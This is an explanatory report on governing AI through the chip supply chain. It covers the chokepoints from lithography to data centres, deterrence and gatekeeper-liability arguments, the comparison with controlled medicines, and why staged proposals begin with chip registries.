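# Regulating AI through the chip supply chain: how staged control works and why enforcement starts there

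## AI chips, who makes them, and where they can be controlled

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Governments make rules for the companies that manufacture, sell and house specialised AI processors, and through those companies they learn about, and sometimes limit, what AI developers do. The United States already requires licences for sending advanced AI chips to certain countries, and the US, Britain and the European Union all pay for public computing facilities for AI. Researchers have proposed going much further, with official records of where chips are, checks on who rents them, and possibly limits on the largest projects. These are upstream rules, which bind the makers and hosts of compute, as opposed to downstream rules, which bind the people who release, deploy or use AI systems.

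The case for regulating AI through the chip supply chain is that very few firms make AI chips, and at some manufacturing steps there is only one.

### Why training takes thousands of chips

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and also the hardware that supplies it. The relevant hardware is the AI chip, a high-end data-centre processor built for AI work, unlike the chips in phones and laptops.

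An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, chips process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts the data well. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on numbers with decimals.

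An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. This is an example of a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that rate, one H100 would need a little over 3,000 years to reach the threshold, and 20,000 would need about two months. In practice they would take longer, because each chip holds part of the work and spends some of its time waiting for results from the others. The chips have to exchange these results constantly over very fast links, which is also why developers put them together in large data centres instead of scattering them.

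*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys grew much more slowly, doubling every two to two and a half years, or between 35-fold and 90-fold over thirteen years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on chips and building larger clusters. They kept spending because a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase, a pattern researchers call scaling laws.

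A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips for inference, but serving millions of users takes a great many copies. Sastry and colleagues conclude that inference uses most of the world's AI compute. They cite Google, which put inference at 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business, which put it at 90% of its workload. These figures are old, but the share is unlikely to have fallen sharply since, because many more people now use AI.

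A data-centre operator can often tell training from inference without reading customers' stored data. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a short summary of the longer report, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that inference clusters need constant internet traffic, while training clusters typically read data held on site. Scale matters more to a regulator. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, involves a few enormous jobs at a few sites. Inference jobs range from tiny to huge, and the tiny ones can run almost anywhere.

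### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The AI chip supply chain has several chokepoints, which are steps that nearly all AI chips must pass through and that very few firms control. How useful each one is to a regulator depends on how many firms control it and how much of what they handle is related to AI.

Chips start out as discs of silicon called wafers. A lithography machine projects light onto the wafer in the pattern of the circuit, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new lithography machines of all types in 2025, down from 380 in 2024. *Lithography systems* (heise online, 2026) reports that ASML sold 67 new machines in the first quarter of 2026 and that EUV accounted for two-thirds of its revenue from machines.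 The machines are so few and so large that a regulator with ASML's cooperation could know where each one is.

A government could also keep track of lithography machines after they are sold, because they need servicing. Servicing and upgrading equipment that customers already own brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. A government could therefore withhold maintenance of old machines as well as sales of new ones. But lithography machines print every kind of chip. A third of the machines ASML sold in 2025 went to China for factories using older processes, Tom's Hardware reports. A regulator could use a count of machines to estimate roughly how many advanced chips a country could produce, but would learn very little about how many would be AI chips. It is also disputed whether a determined manufacturer could manage without EUV machines, though far less efficiently.

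Fabrication is next. A fabrication plant, or fab, turns wafers into working circuits, and the industry sorts fabs by "node", a generation label in nanometres that no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. At the advanced nodes that AI chips use, Epoch AI puts the share of Taiwan's TSMC at about 90%. Other figures for TSMC's dominance are lower because they measure a wider market:

- Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives it 75% of all contract chipmaking, old nodes included, with Samsung at 6% and China's SMIC at 5%.
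- The market researcher TrendForce had it at 72.5% for the previous quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).
- Zeng (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects 44% for the year on a broader definition that also takes in companies manufacturing their own chips.

The 90% figure is the relevant one for AI chips, because most current AI chips are made on versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

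TSMC knows how many wafers it has made of each design and for whom. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took only about 11% of the world's advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took most of the rest. A rule on all advanced wafers would therefore mainly affect Apple and its competitors. A rule on AI chip designs is more practical because the designs are easy to recognise by their dense blocks of circuitry for multiplying matrices and their connections to unusually large amounts of very fast memory.

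That memory is a separate chokepoint. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make essentially all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix's share was down from 64% a year earlier, and it may since have lost the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter, against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein based the estimate on Korean export statistics for the provinces where each company makes or packages its memory. A regulator with a right to inspect the companies' books could track the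 trade much better than a bank can from public data.

Packaging joins the processor and memory. The leading method, which TSMC calls CoWoS, sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections. Epoch AI describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under TSMC's control, and almost all of it goes to AI. Estimates of the four US designers' share range from 80–85% in late 2025 to over 90% for the whole year. Capacity grew from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and TSMC is now aiming for 125,000.

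A regulator who could watch only one step might do best to choose packaging. One main company does this work, nearly all the chips that pass through its packaging line are AI chips, and each chip is by then finished and can be counted. ASML is just as dominant in its field, but its machines are used to make chips of all kinds. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is nearly as good a choice, but three companies make it.

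The company that designs a chip usually owns the finished product and decides who gets it. According to Epoch AI data summarised in *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of total AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's supply most of the rest. Older sources often put Nvidia's share at over 90% because they count only graphics processors (GPUs), which excludes the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. Nvidia and AMD sell to outside customers, so their order books show who is buying. Google and Amazon have so far mostly installed their own chips in their own buildings, so there may be no sale of those chips to record.

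Bare chips then go to contract manufacturers, who mount them in servers and racks with power supplies, cooling and networking. Servers built around GPUs brought in $68.9 billion in one quarter of early 2026, more than half of the $122.6 billion in total server revenue (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion*). Foxconn's chairman says his company has more than 40% of the AI server market, TVBS News reports. TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) lists Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta as the main beneficiaries of demand and forecasts more than two million AI servers for the year.

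Assemblers get little attention in policy papers and probably deserve more. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer can be an assembler, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, and then the vendor's accounts do not show who will run the chips. The assembler knows who will, or at least where it sent the server.

Most of the servers end up with a few very large American companies. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter and all Chinese companies together about 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though that 5% excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. All of the five American companies except Meta rent out chips. Amazon, Microsoft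 and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud services of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research figures reported in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026).

A list of chip owners would barely include OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important AI developers in the world, because they rent nearly all their compute. Cloud companies could fill that gap, since they know who rents what and for how long. Apart from data center operators, they are also the only firms in the supply chain that can take compute away from someone who already has it, and they can do it in minutes. However, much of the compute they own isn't used for frontier models. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes elsewhere, and Google and Meta use a good deal of theirs to choose which posts and ads people see.

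Finally, the data centres that house AI chips are hard to hide. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A site like that needs permits, a power connection and a great deal of construction. They cite an estimate of about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023, and there must be more now. Satellites can find these sites but can't see inside them, and most big data centres are full of ordinary servers.

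| Step | Main firms | What a regulator could observe | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (sole maker of EUV machines) | Buyer and site of each machine | New machines, parts, servicing |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung far behind | Wafers made, by design and customer | Production of a particular design |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks sold, by buyer | Memory for chipmakers outside the rules |
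| Packaging | TSMC | Number of finished AI chips, by model | Completion of the chip |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | First buyer and serial numbers | Sales, software updates, support |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta | Which chips are in which server, and its destination | Delivery |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Who rents chips, how many, for how long | Access, immediately |
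| Data centre | About 140 very large sites in 2023 | Location, power use, construction | Permits, grid connection |

### Why compute and not something else

A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people to build an AI model. Sastry and colleagues argue that the computing power that chips provide is the ingredient a government can control, and they give four reasons.

Compute is detectable for the same reasons that a 25-megawatt building is. It is excludable because whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A hacker may get in for a while but loses access once the owner notices. Compute is also quantifiable, since chips can be counted and each model has known specifications for speed, memory and communication with other chips. Finally, its supply is concentrated. Some steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers,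 while each dual-use product on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of states that coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute.

The report's authors graded every input on the same four properties, along with the finished model:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
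|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These grades are judgements, and several are debatable. The general pattern is hard to dispute, though, and copying explains most of it. Only one developer can use a chip at a given moment, but any number can use copies of the same data or algorithm. Once a researcher publishes a method, anyone can use it, even if the paper is later taken down. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

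Model weights are the most striking case. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips and a building the size of several football fields, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model are a file of one or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary consumer hard drive. If the developer publishes that file, making the model open-weight, or a thief takes it, no one can call the copies back. This fits the table's bottom row. Only a handful of developers build frontier models, so they are easy to find, but finding every copy of their models is close to impossible.

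Compute still constrains people who have a copy of a model's weights, because they need chips to run the model and many chips to run it for many users. Someone who wants to run only a few copies privately doesn't need many, and Sastry and colleagues concede that governing compute works less well for small deployments, especially when the weights are freely available.

Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which could gain from rules that its smaller competitors would find harder to meet. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this conflict of interest and call suspicion about it healthy. It doesn't affect the physical facts, which anyone can check against market data, but it is a reason for caution about what governments should do with those facts.

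The report describes three capacities that compute could give a government. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could get this information from cloud companies' reports on large training runs or from a chip registry. The registry would be an official record of each AI chip's identity, owner and location, which owners would update whenever they sold or moved a chip. The second is allocation, which means influencing who gets compute. This is mostly done through subsidies, such as the American and British programmes that give academics access to computing, but the report also discusses a large public reserve of chips that a government could release or hold back to change the pace of AI development.

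Enforcement, the last of the three, means responding when someone breaks the rules. The simplest response is to cut off the violator's cloud account. The report also discusses more exotic ideas. One is a chip that can link at high speed with only a limited number of others, which would prevent anyone from building a giant cluster out of them. No such chip existed when the report was written. Another is a shared digital "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, which would require several parties to agree before a run could begin. Nuclear weapons have similar locks that stop one person from using them alone.

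The ideas in that list vary widely in readiness. Cloud companies already keep most of the information that a reporting rule would require, while a shared start switch would need years of research. The authors disagree about which measures are desirable, and they recommend not regulating small-scale computing.

### Stock and flow

Chip controls can apply to the stock of AI chips already in place or to the flow of new ones. Nearly every control in the upper part of the supply chain works on the flow. If a government stops Nvidia from selling to a company, the chips that company has already bought keep working.

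The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the rated computing power of one H100, so one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3. How long chips last is disputed, but most people in the industry would say several years.

Cutting off new chips is effective because world capacity has been multiplying by about 3.3 each year. If a company that would have kept up with that growth lost its supply today, after one year it would have about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after two years about 9%, even if none of its chips broke down. It could still do everything it does now, but it could no longer compete to train larger models.

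How soon a control takes effect depends on where in the supply chain it applies. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before a chip ships and fabrication of the processor roughly 16 weeks before. Data centres then need weeks or months to get delivered chips running. An order to stop packaging would therefore start to take effect within a few months. Stopping the sale of lithography machines would not affect chip output this year, or probably next year, because existing fabs would keep producing with the machines they have.

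But the effects of a rule on chipmaking machines, and of any mistake in it, last far longer. A country that receives chips it shouldn't have had gains a few years of extra computing, until the chips wear out or fall too far behind, while a country that receives the machines can make chips for many years. This is a particular problem for agreements between states, because a government could join, import equipment as a member in good standing, build up its own chip industry, and then leave. The obvious precaution is to approve chip sales between members almost automatically but examine each sale of chipmaking equipment carefully. If monitoring turned out to be unworkable, members could stop making AI chips entirely, which would remove the problem of diversion but also give up any benefits the chips might have brought.

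Buyers can also stockpile if they expect a restriction. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, around the time a new round of US export controls closed off that market.

To control existing chips, a regulator has to go through whoever owns or houses them, so it first has to know who that is. Rapid growth in computing capacity makes this easier. If capacity kept growing at its recent rate, a registry that opened tomorrow and recorded only new chips would cover about 70% of the world's AI compute after one year and 90% after two. If growth slowed, whether because of policy or for commercial reasons, the older, unrecorded chips would make up a large share of compute for longer.

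That is part of the appeal of what this report calls the staged approach, a family of proposals with no single official programme behind it. Each starts with records and reports from a few firms and adds limits on use later if conditions call for them.

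## Why rules are easier to enforce against a few suppliers

The staged approach starts with a few suppliers because its supporters expect governments to find rules easier to enforce there than among the many businesses that use AI. Their argument has four premises:

- A regulator has only a few parties to watch.
- Those parties handle physical goods, which inspectors can count.
- They are large firms with a lot to lose.
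- They can withhold chips or computing time before anyone does harm with them.

This is mostly true of the companies that make AI chips, and less true of those that resell them or rent them out. How much this difference matters depends on what makes a company obey a rule.

### What it takes to deter a violation

In the simplest model, a company compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with the penalty, multiplied by the chance that someone catches it. The rule deters when:

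gain from breaking the rule < chance of detection × penalty

Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, cites a source that describes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law passed after the Enron accounting scandal, as based on the same comparison.

Suppose a regulator can carry out 1,000 inspections a year. It could visit each of 50 facilities 20 times, but each of 100,000 businesses that deploy AI would have only a 1% chance of a visit. If breaking the rule is worth $1 million, the penalty for those businesses has to be above $100 million to deter them, even if every inspection finds the violation. For a facility that gets 20 visits, a penalty above $1 million is enough.

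Real inspectors miss things, so the table also shows what happens if an inspection finds a violation only one time in five.

| | 50 facilities | 100,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year, each | 20 | 0.01 |
| Chance of detection if inspections always succeed | 100% | 1% |
| Penalty needed to deter a $1 million gain | Over $1 million | Over $100 million |
| Chance of detection if one inspection in five succeeds | 98.8% | 0.2% |
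| Penalty needed to deter a $1 million gain | Over $1.01 million | Over $500 million |

The 98.8% figure applies only if each visit has an independent chance of finding the violation. If an operator hides it where inspectors never look, twenty visits are no more likely to find it than one.

A $100 million penalty also does little to deter a business that has only $5 million. The most it can lose is $5 million, so to deter a $1 million gain the regulator would have to catch at least 20% of violators. Across 100,000 deployers, that would take 20,000 inspections a year, even if every inspection caught any violation. Kraakman (1998) explains in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* that people who can't pay for the damage they do have too little reason to be careful, which is the standard argument for holding their employers liable as well.

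The example somewhat exaggerates the disadvantage of downstream rules. Regulators follow up complaints and news reports rather than choosing businesses at random, so the worst offenders have a better than 1% chance of a visit. The example also gives everyone the same $1 million gain, when a chip company could make hundreds of millions from one illegal order. Still, a regulator would need extraordinarily good tips to make up the difference between 1% and nearly 100%.

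### How well the premises hold

Regulators have the fewest parties to oversee at the stage where companies make and package the chips. That number grows with every resale, and smugglers have exploited this to evade American export controls. It is still far smaller than the number of people who could misuse a model, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run it on a few chips.

Counting works well because AI chips are a tiny part of the chip industry. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 they made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Several companies also handle each AI chip, so a regulator can compare their records. If the packaging company reports 100,000 finished chips and the designer reports selling 95,000, an inspector knows before visiting anyone that there are 5,000 chips to account for. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* describes something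 similar in finance, where the lawyers, bankers and accountants on one deal form an "interlocking web" of protection against fraud.

Counting chips shows who has them and where, but not what they are computing. It also misses hidden chips. Some ordinary data centres are underground, but Sastry and colleagues knew of no underground AI supercomputers.

Large firms are better targets for penalties because they can pay them. Bramble (2014) gives this as one reason copyright holders go after online intermediaries instead of individual infringers; another is that intermediaries can track and expel users. But size doesn't guarantee that a firm will look for violations. Suppose a government fines a cloud company whenever a customer breaks the rules, and the best evidence is in the company's own logs. The company then has a reason to keep poor logs, because more monitoring prevents more misconduct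 but also produces more evidence against the company. Jennifer Arlen identified this effect in 1994, in work on corporate crime that Kraakman reviews.

The usual solution is to penalise the firm for failing to take reasonable steps, whether or not anyone caused harm. A duty to keep records works this way, because a missing record is itself a violation. A regulator can check for missing records without proving what a customer did with the chips. This is a good reason to begin with record-keeping, which is also inexpensive.

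The power to withhold supply matters most when penalties can't work. Sastry and colleagues, who note that governments usually prefer to punish harm after it happens, would reserve controls on compute for cases where the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for. They point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts the ingredients of chemical weapons for similar reasons. A chipmaker's refusal to sell works even against a criminal gang or a hostile state that doesn't fear American courts. But it doesn't affect chips the buyer already has.

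### Making suppliers police their customers

When regulators can't deter wrongdoers directly, they often make someone else responsible for stopping them. Kraakman (1986) set out the theory in *Gatekeepers*. He defined a gatekeeper as a private party who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who could refuse to approve false accounts. Gatekeeper liability penalizes gatekeepers who cooperate anyway.

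Kraakman thought this was a good idea only under certain conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty will deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
- They can and will prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
- The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

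He also counted the costs to innocent people who deal with the same gatekeepers.

A government could require the leading AI developers to report their own training runs, and ordinary penalties might be enough to enforce this because these companies are rich, famous and easy to sue. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is worth having only if, together with penalties on the wrongdoers and their firms, it deters at lower cost than the alternatives, which is very hard to establish. By that standard, requiring a cloud company to report OpenAI's training runs adds little except a check on OpenAI's own reports. Supplier duties are more useful against foreign military programmes, criminals and buyers who operate through shell companies, and where the possible harm is so great that a penalty afterwards would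 be pointless.

The condition about incentives is easy to meet. Chip companies make money from every sale, and Sastry and colleagues warn that cloud companies have a profit motive to give too many customers access. Concern for their reputation could restrain them, but it hasn't been enough to prevent misconduct in other industries. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a working paper on companies that certify the quality of other people's products, notes that even the most established certifiers face repeated accusations of laxity and self-dealing. Its most striking example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

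Whether suppliers can stop a determined customer depends on where else the customer can go. Kraakman writes that gatekeeping against deliberate misconduct works largely to the extent that wrongdoers can't easily contract around the honest gatekeepers. Nobody can easily get round TSMC, because no other company can make comparable chips in such quantities. Cloud companies are much easier to get round, since a customer whom Amazon turns away can try Oracle, then a smaller provider, then one abroad. A rule on cloud companies therefore has to cover nearly all of them, in several countries, while a rule on chipmaking could work by covering very few companies.

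A supplier that can refuse a customer may still be unwilling to. Laby divides gatekeepers into independent ones, such as auditors, and ones who depend on their clients, such as lawyers. Citing psychology research, he argues that dependent gatekeepers are worse at the job because unconscious bias affects their judgement even if they mean to be honest. This is why American rules make audit partners leave a client after a set period.

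AI suppliers are unusually dependent on the customers they would police as gatekeepers. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) observe in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had formed "compute partnerships" with large American technology companies. A cloud company would therefore often be policing a business partner whose success its own revenue depends on. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues would prefer that the regulator decide the conditions for access and the cloud company supply the technical means to carry them out.

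Cloud companies' main advantage as gatekeepers is probably the low cost of checking customers, because they already know how many chip hours each customer uses, on what type of chip, and how the chips are networked. A government can also limit the checks to very large customers. Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting enough computing for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, which is beyond the means of any individual or university laboratory. Chipmakers would find it harder to comply with a law that expected them to know who ends up with their chips. They know the first buyer well, but they would have to investigate several other companies to find out about the fourth buyer.

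Kraakman also distinguished three gatekeeper roles, which Zittrain summarises. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches a client closely over a long period. A cloud company that reports a very large training run is a whistleblower, and a chip vendor that refuses a buyer on a government blacklist is a bouncer. A cloud company acting as a chaperone would have to follow what its customers were computing and judge whether it was dangerous, which would require far more expertise and intrusion. The staged approach starts with reports and could add simple refusals without making anyone a chaperone.

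Gatekeeping can also fail when people no longer need the gatekeeper. Zittrain's example is Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost a copyright case in the US Supreme Court in 2005. The decision had no practical effect on how people distributed and used such software, because the newest versions no longer needed a central service that a court could shut down. Regulating AI through chips is less vulnerable to this problem, because an H100 is a physical product that can't be downloaded. But if developers learned to train frontier models on scattered consumer hardware, they would depend much less on the companies that governments can regulate.

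### The comparison with controlled medicines

Scott Alexander's July 2026 blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, compares chip regulation with the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The post defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, against people who had called it a "global panopticon".

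Alexander thinks regulating chips under Plan A would be easier than regulating Xanax, because chip factories are fewer and belong to bigger companies. Factories that make medicines like Xanax have to register with the government and accept inspections. Pharmacies that buy the medicines have to do the same, and also show that their premises are secure. Each sale to a patient goes into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register and accept inspections in much the same way, and a customer would need permission to resell a chip.

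Xanax is cheap despite the medicine rules, at $14 for a month's supply. But the rules cause doctors and patients a great deal of aggravation, with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. For chips, Alexander guesses that prices would rise by "a few percent", and he compares this with the price of a given amount of computing power, which falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 5% increase in about seven weeks.

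He estimates that regulation would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying they are to work in, to about the 95th. A footnote gives three separate guesses: his own, from the 40th to the 75th; a chip expert's, from the 20th to the 95th; and the AI model Claude Fable's, from the 60th to the 97th. All three put the industry among the more heavily burdened ones after regulation, but the guesses differ on how burdened it is now, and the expert's increase is about twice as large as either of the others.

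The analogy is good evidence that registering factories and inspecting warehouses doesn't require a police state. It is weaker evidence that the system would work, because American distributors were subject to the same kind of registration when they shipped the opioid painkillers that fed an epidemic of addiction. The records existed, but the authorities did too little with them.

A pill is used once, but a chip works for years and can be resold, so a chip registry has to keep tracking each chip after its first sale. Enforcement also depends on legal access. Most people with a medical need for Xanax can get it legally, and Alexander contrasts controlled medicines with cocaine, where prohibition led to police raids and drug cartels. If governments only record chip sales, nearly every buyer will have a legal supplier and little reason to look for an illegal one. As governments refuse more buyers,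 the chip trade will become more like the cocaine trade.

Medicines also have nothing like the most drastic part of Plan A, which is software in the chips that would eventually let either the US or China stop them at any time. The comparison supports the registration and inspection that the staged approach begins with, but it is little evidence for or against remote shutdown.

### Surveillance, state power and capture

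Alexander responds to concerns about surveillance by arguing that people already accept much more than the chip rules would involve. Banks check their customers' identities and can see which businesses they pay. In January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring AI chipmakers to check their customers' identities as banks do, and to prove that those customers check their own customers. Hardly anyone noticed. But people's tolerance of existing surveillance is a weak argument for adding more. His better argument is that the chip rules apply to factories and data centres, and nobody would inspect a laptop.

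Cloud reporting affects ordinary users more directly. Sastry and colleagues accept that reports on customers' computing could expose personal information and trade secrets, and that a government database of them would attract spies and thieves. If a leak revealed how much computing went into a model, rivals would know what it would cost to copy. To limit these risks, they would check the identities only of customers who directly buy very large amounts of computing. They also hope for technology that would report to the regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules. Nuclear inspectors have developed similar "information barriers", which confirm facts about a warhead without revealing its design, but the technology for AI chips still needs research.

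People subject to private gatekeeping also have fewer protections than they would against the state. A cloud company, for example, can close an account without first holding a hearing. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the traditional theory treats the people subject to gatekeeping only as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* sees promise in using large firms as enforcers for regulators with small budgets, but warns that a badly designed system creates "unaccountable authority".

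The danger from governments themselves is harder to answer. Sastry and colleagues write that centralised power has historically helped rulers suppress dissent and entrench inequality, and has led to poor economic decisions. Heim and colleagues add that officials would have more opportunities for corruption, and conclude that "some things are better ungoverned." Alexander replies that power will probably become concentrated anyway if nobody intervenes, because one company may win the AI race. Plan A is supposed to spread capabilities among many companies and countries. But he admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the plan's ban on training new open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it.

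This worry applies to the staged approach even if the first stage is harmless. A registry stays in place when the government changes, and a later government that wants to decide who may use AI could use its list of chips and owners.

Having few suppliers raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies control the regulator, because officials deal with the same people year after year and depend on them for technical knowledge. Those companies may then ask for rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't.

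Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards. The first four are to exclude small-scale computing and chips that aren't for AI, protect privacy, reserve controls for harms that justify prevention, and review the rules at least once a year. The fifth is to set legal limits, by statute if possible, on which controls a regulator may use, what information it may demand and from whom. Companies and the public could comment on new rules and challenge them in court, and the regulator would have internal inspectors, protect whistleblowers and publish reports.

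The exclusion of small users depends on the annual review. If the price of computing keeps falling by 30% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $17 million in five years and $3 million in ten. A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would by then cover many ordinary businesses. The legal limits should restrain an overzealous regulator and make regulatory capture easier to spot, but they offer much less protection against a government with the votes to repeal them.

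### Bargaining power and harmless customers

The penalty in the deterrence condition is the one a company expects, which may be much smaller than the one in the statute. A regulator can close one of 100,000 AI businesses without noticeably affecting the rest of the economy. If it closed TSMC's packaging lines, it would cut off most of the world's new AI chips, including its own country's supply. Everyone involved knows this, so the threat isn't very believable. TSMC and ASML are also foreign to the United States, and their governments can ask for something in return for helping.

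Fines are more believable, but they have to be very large. Alexander gives the price of an H100 as $40,000, so an order for 20,000 of them would cost $800 million. If half of that were profit, a fine of less than $400 million wouldn't deter the sale even if the seller were certain to be caught, so extra inspections won't help if the law caps fines below that amount. At a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $800 million.

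Very large penalties also lead suppliers to turn away harmless customers. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 million from each customer and would pay $100 million for serving one who broke the rules. If violations always come to light, the company does best to refuse anyone it thinks has more than a 1% chance of being a violator. Among customers just above that threshold, it would turn away almost 99 innocent ones for every violator.

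The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, has made the same complaint about websites, arguing that liability and monitoring costs discourage intermediaries from letting people post at all (CDT 2012). The problem is worse with chips because a buyer can use the same chip to design a medicine or a pathogen, and the seller can't tell which. Sastry and colleagues call compute controls a "blunt tool" for this reason. Governments base export controls, for example, on who the buyer is because they can't reliably see what the buyer does, so the controls also stop scientific work that nobody objects to. Record-keeping rules burden harmless customers much less, since a supplier can record a sale without refusing it.

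## How the proposals divide control into stages

The staged approach begins with recording chip sales and leaves inspections, operating licences and remote shutdown for later. Recording a sale doesn't limit what anyone does with the chip, but supporters have several reasons, some better than others, for starting there.

### Why begin with records

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 2023 American reporting threshold. By the paper's figures, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach that limit in twelve days, and a cluster of 100 in about four months. A country that hadn't located its clusters of this size could pass the ban but would have no good way to detect violations.

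Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They therefore don't think it is enough to record new chips and wait for them to outnumber the old ones. The 15 million H100-equivalents in place in January 2026 will be a small fraction of world capacity in a few years, but many of them will still be able to train models.

Keeping records also takes little effort. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If it turned out useless, a government could close it, and the companies would have lost little but staff time. Shutdown circuits would be much harder to undo, because a manufacturer can't remove them from chips it has already sold. Between rival countries, though,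 even records are hard to reverse, because the United States can't take back a list of its data centres once it has given it to China.

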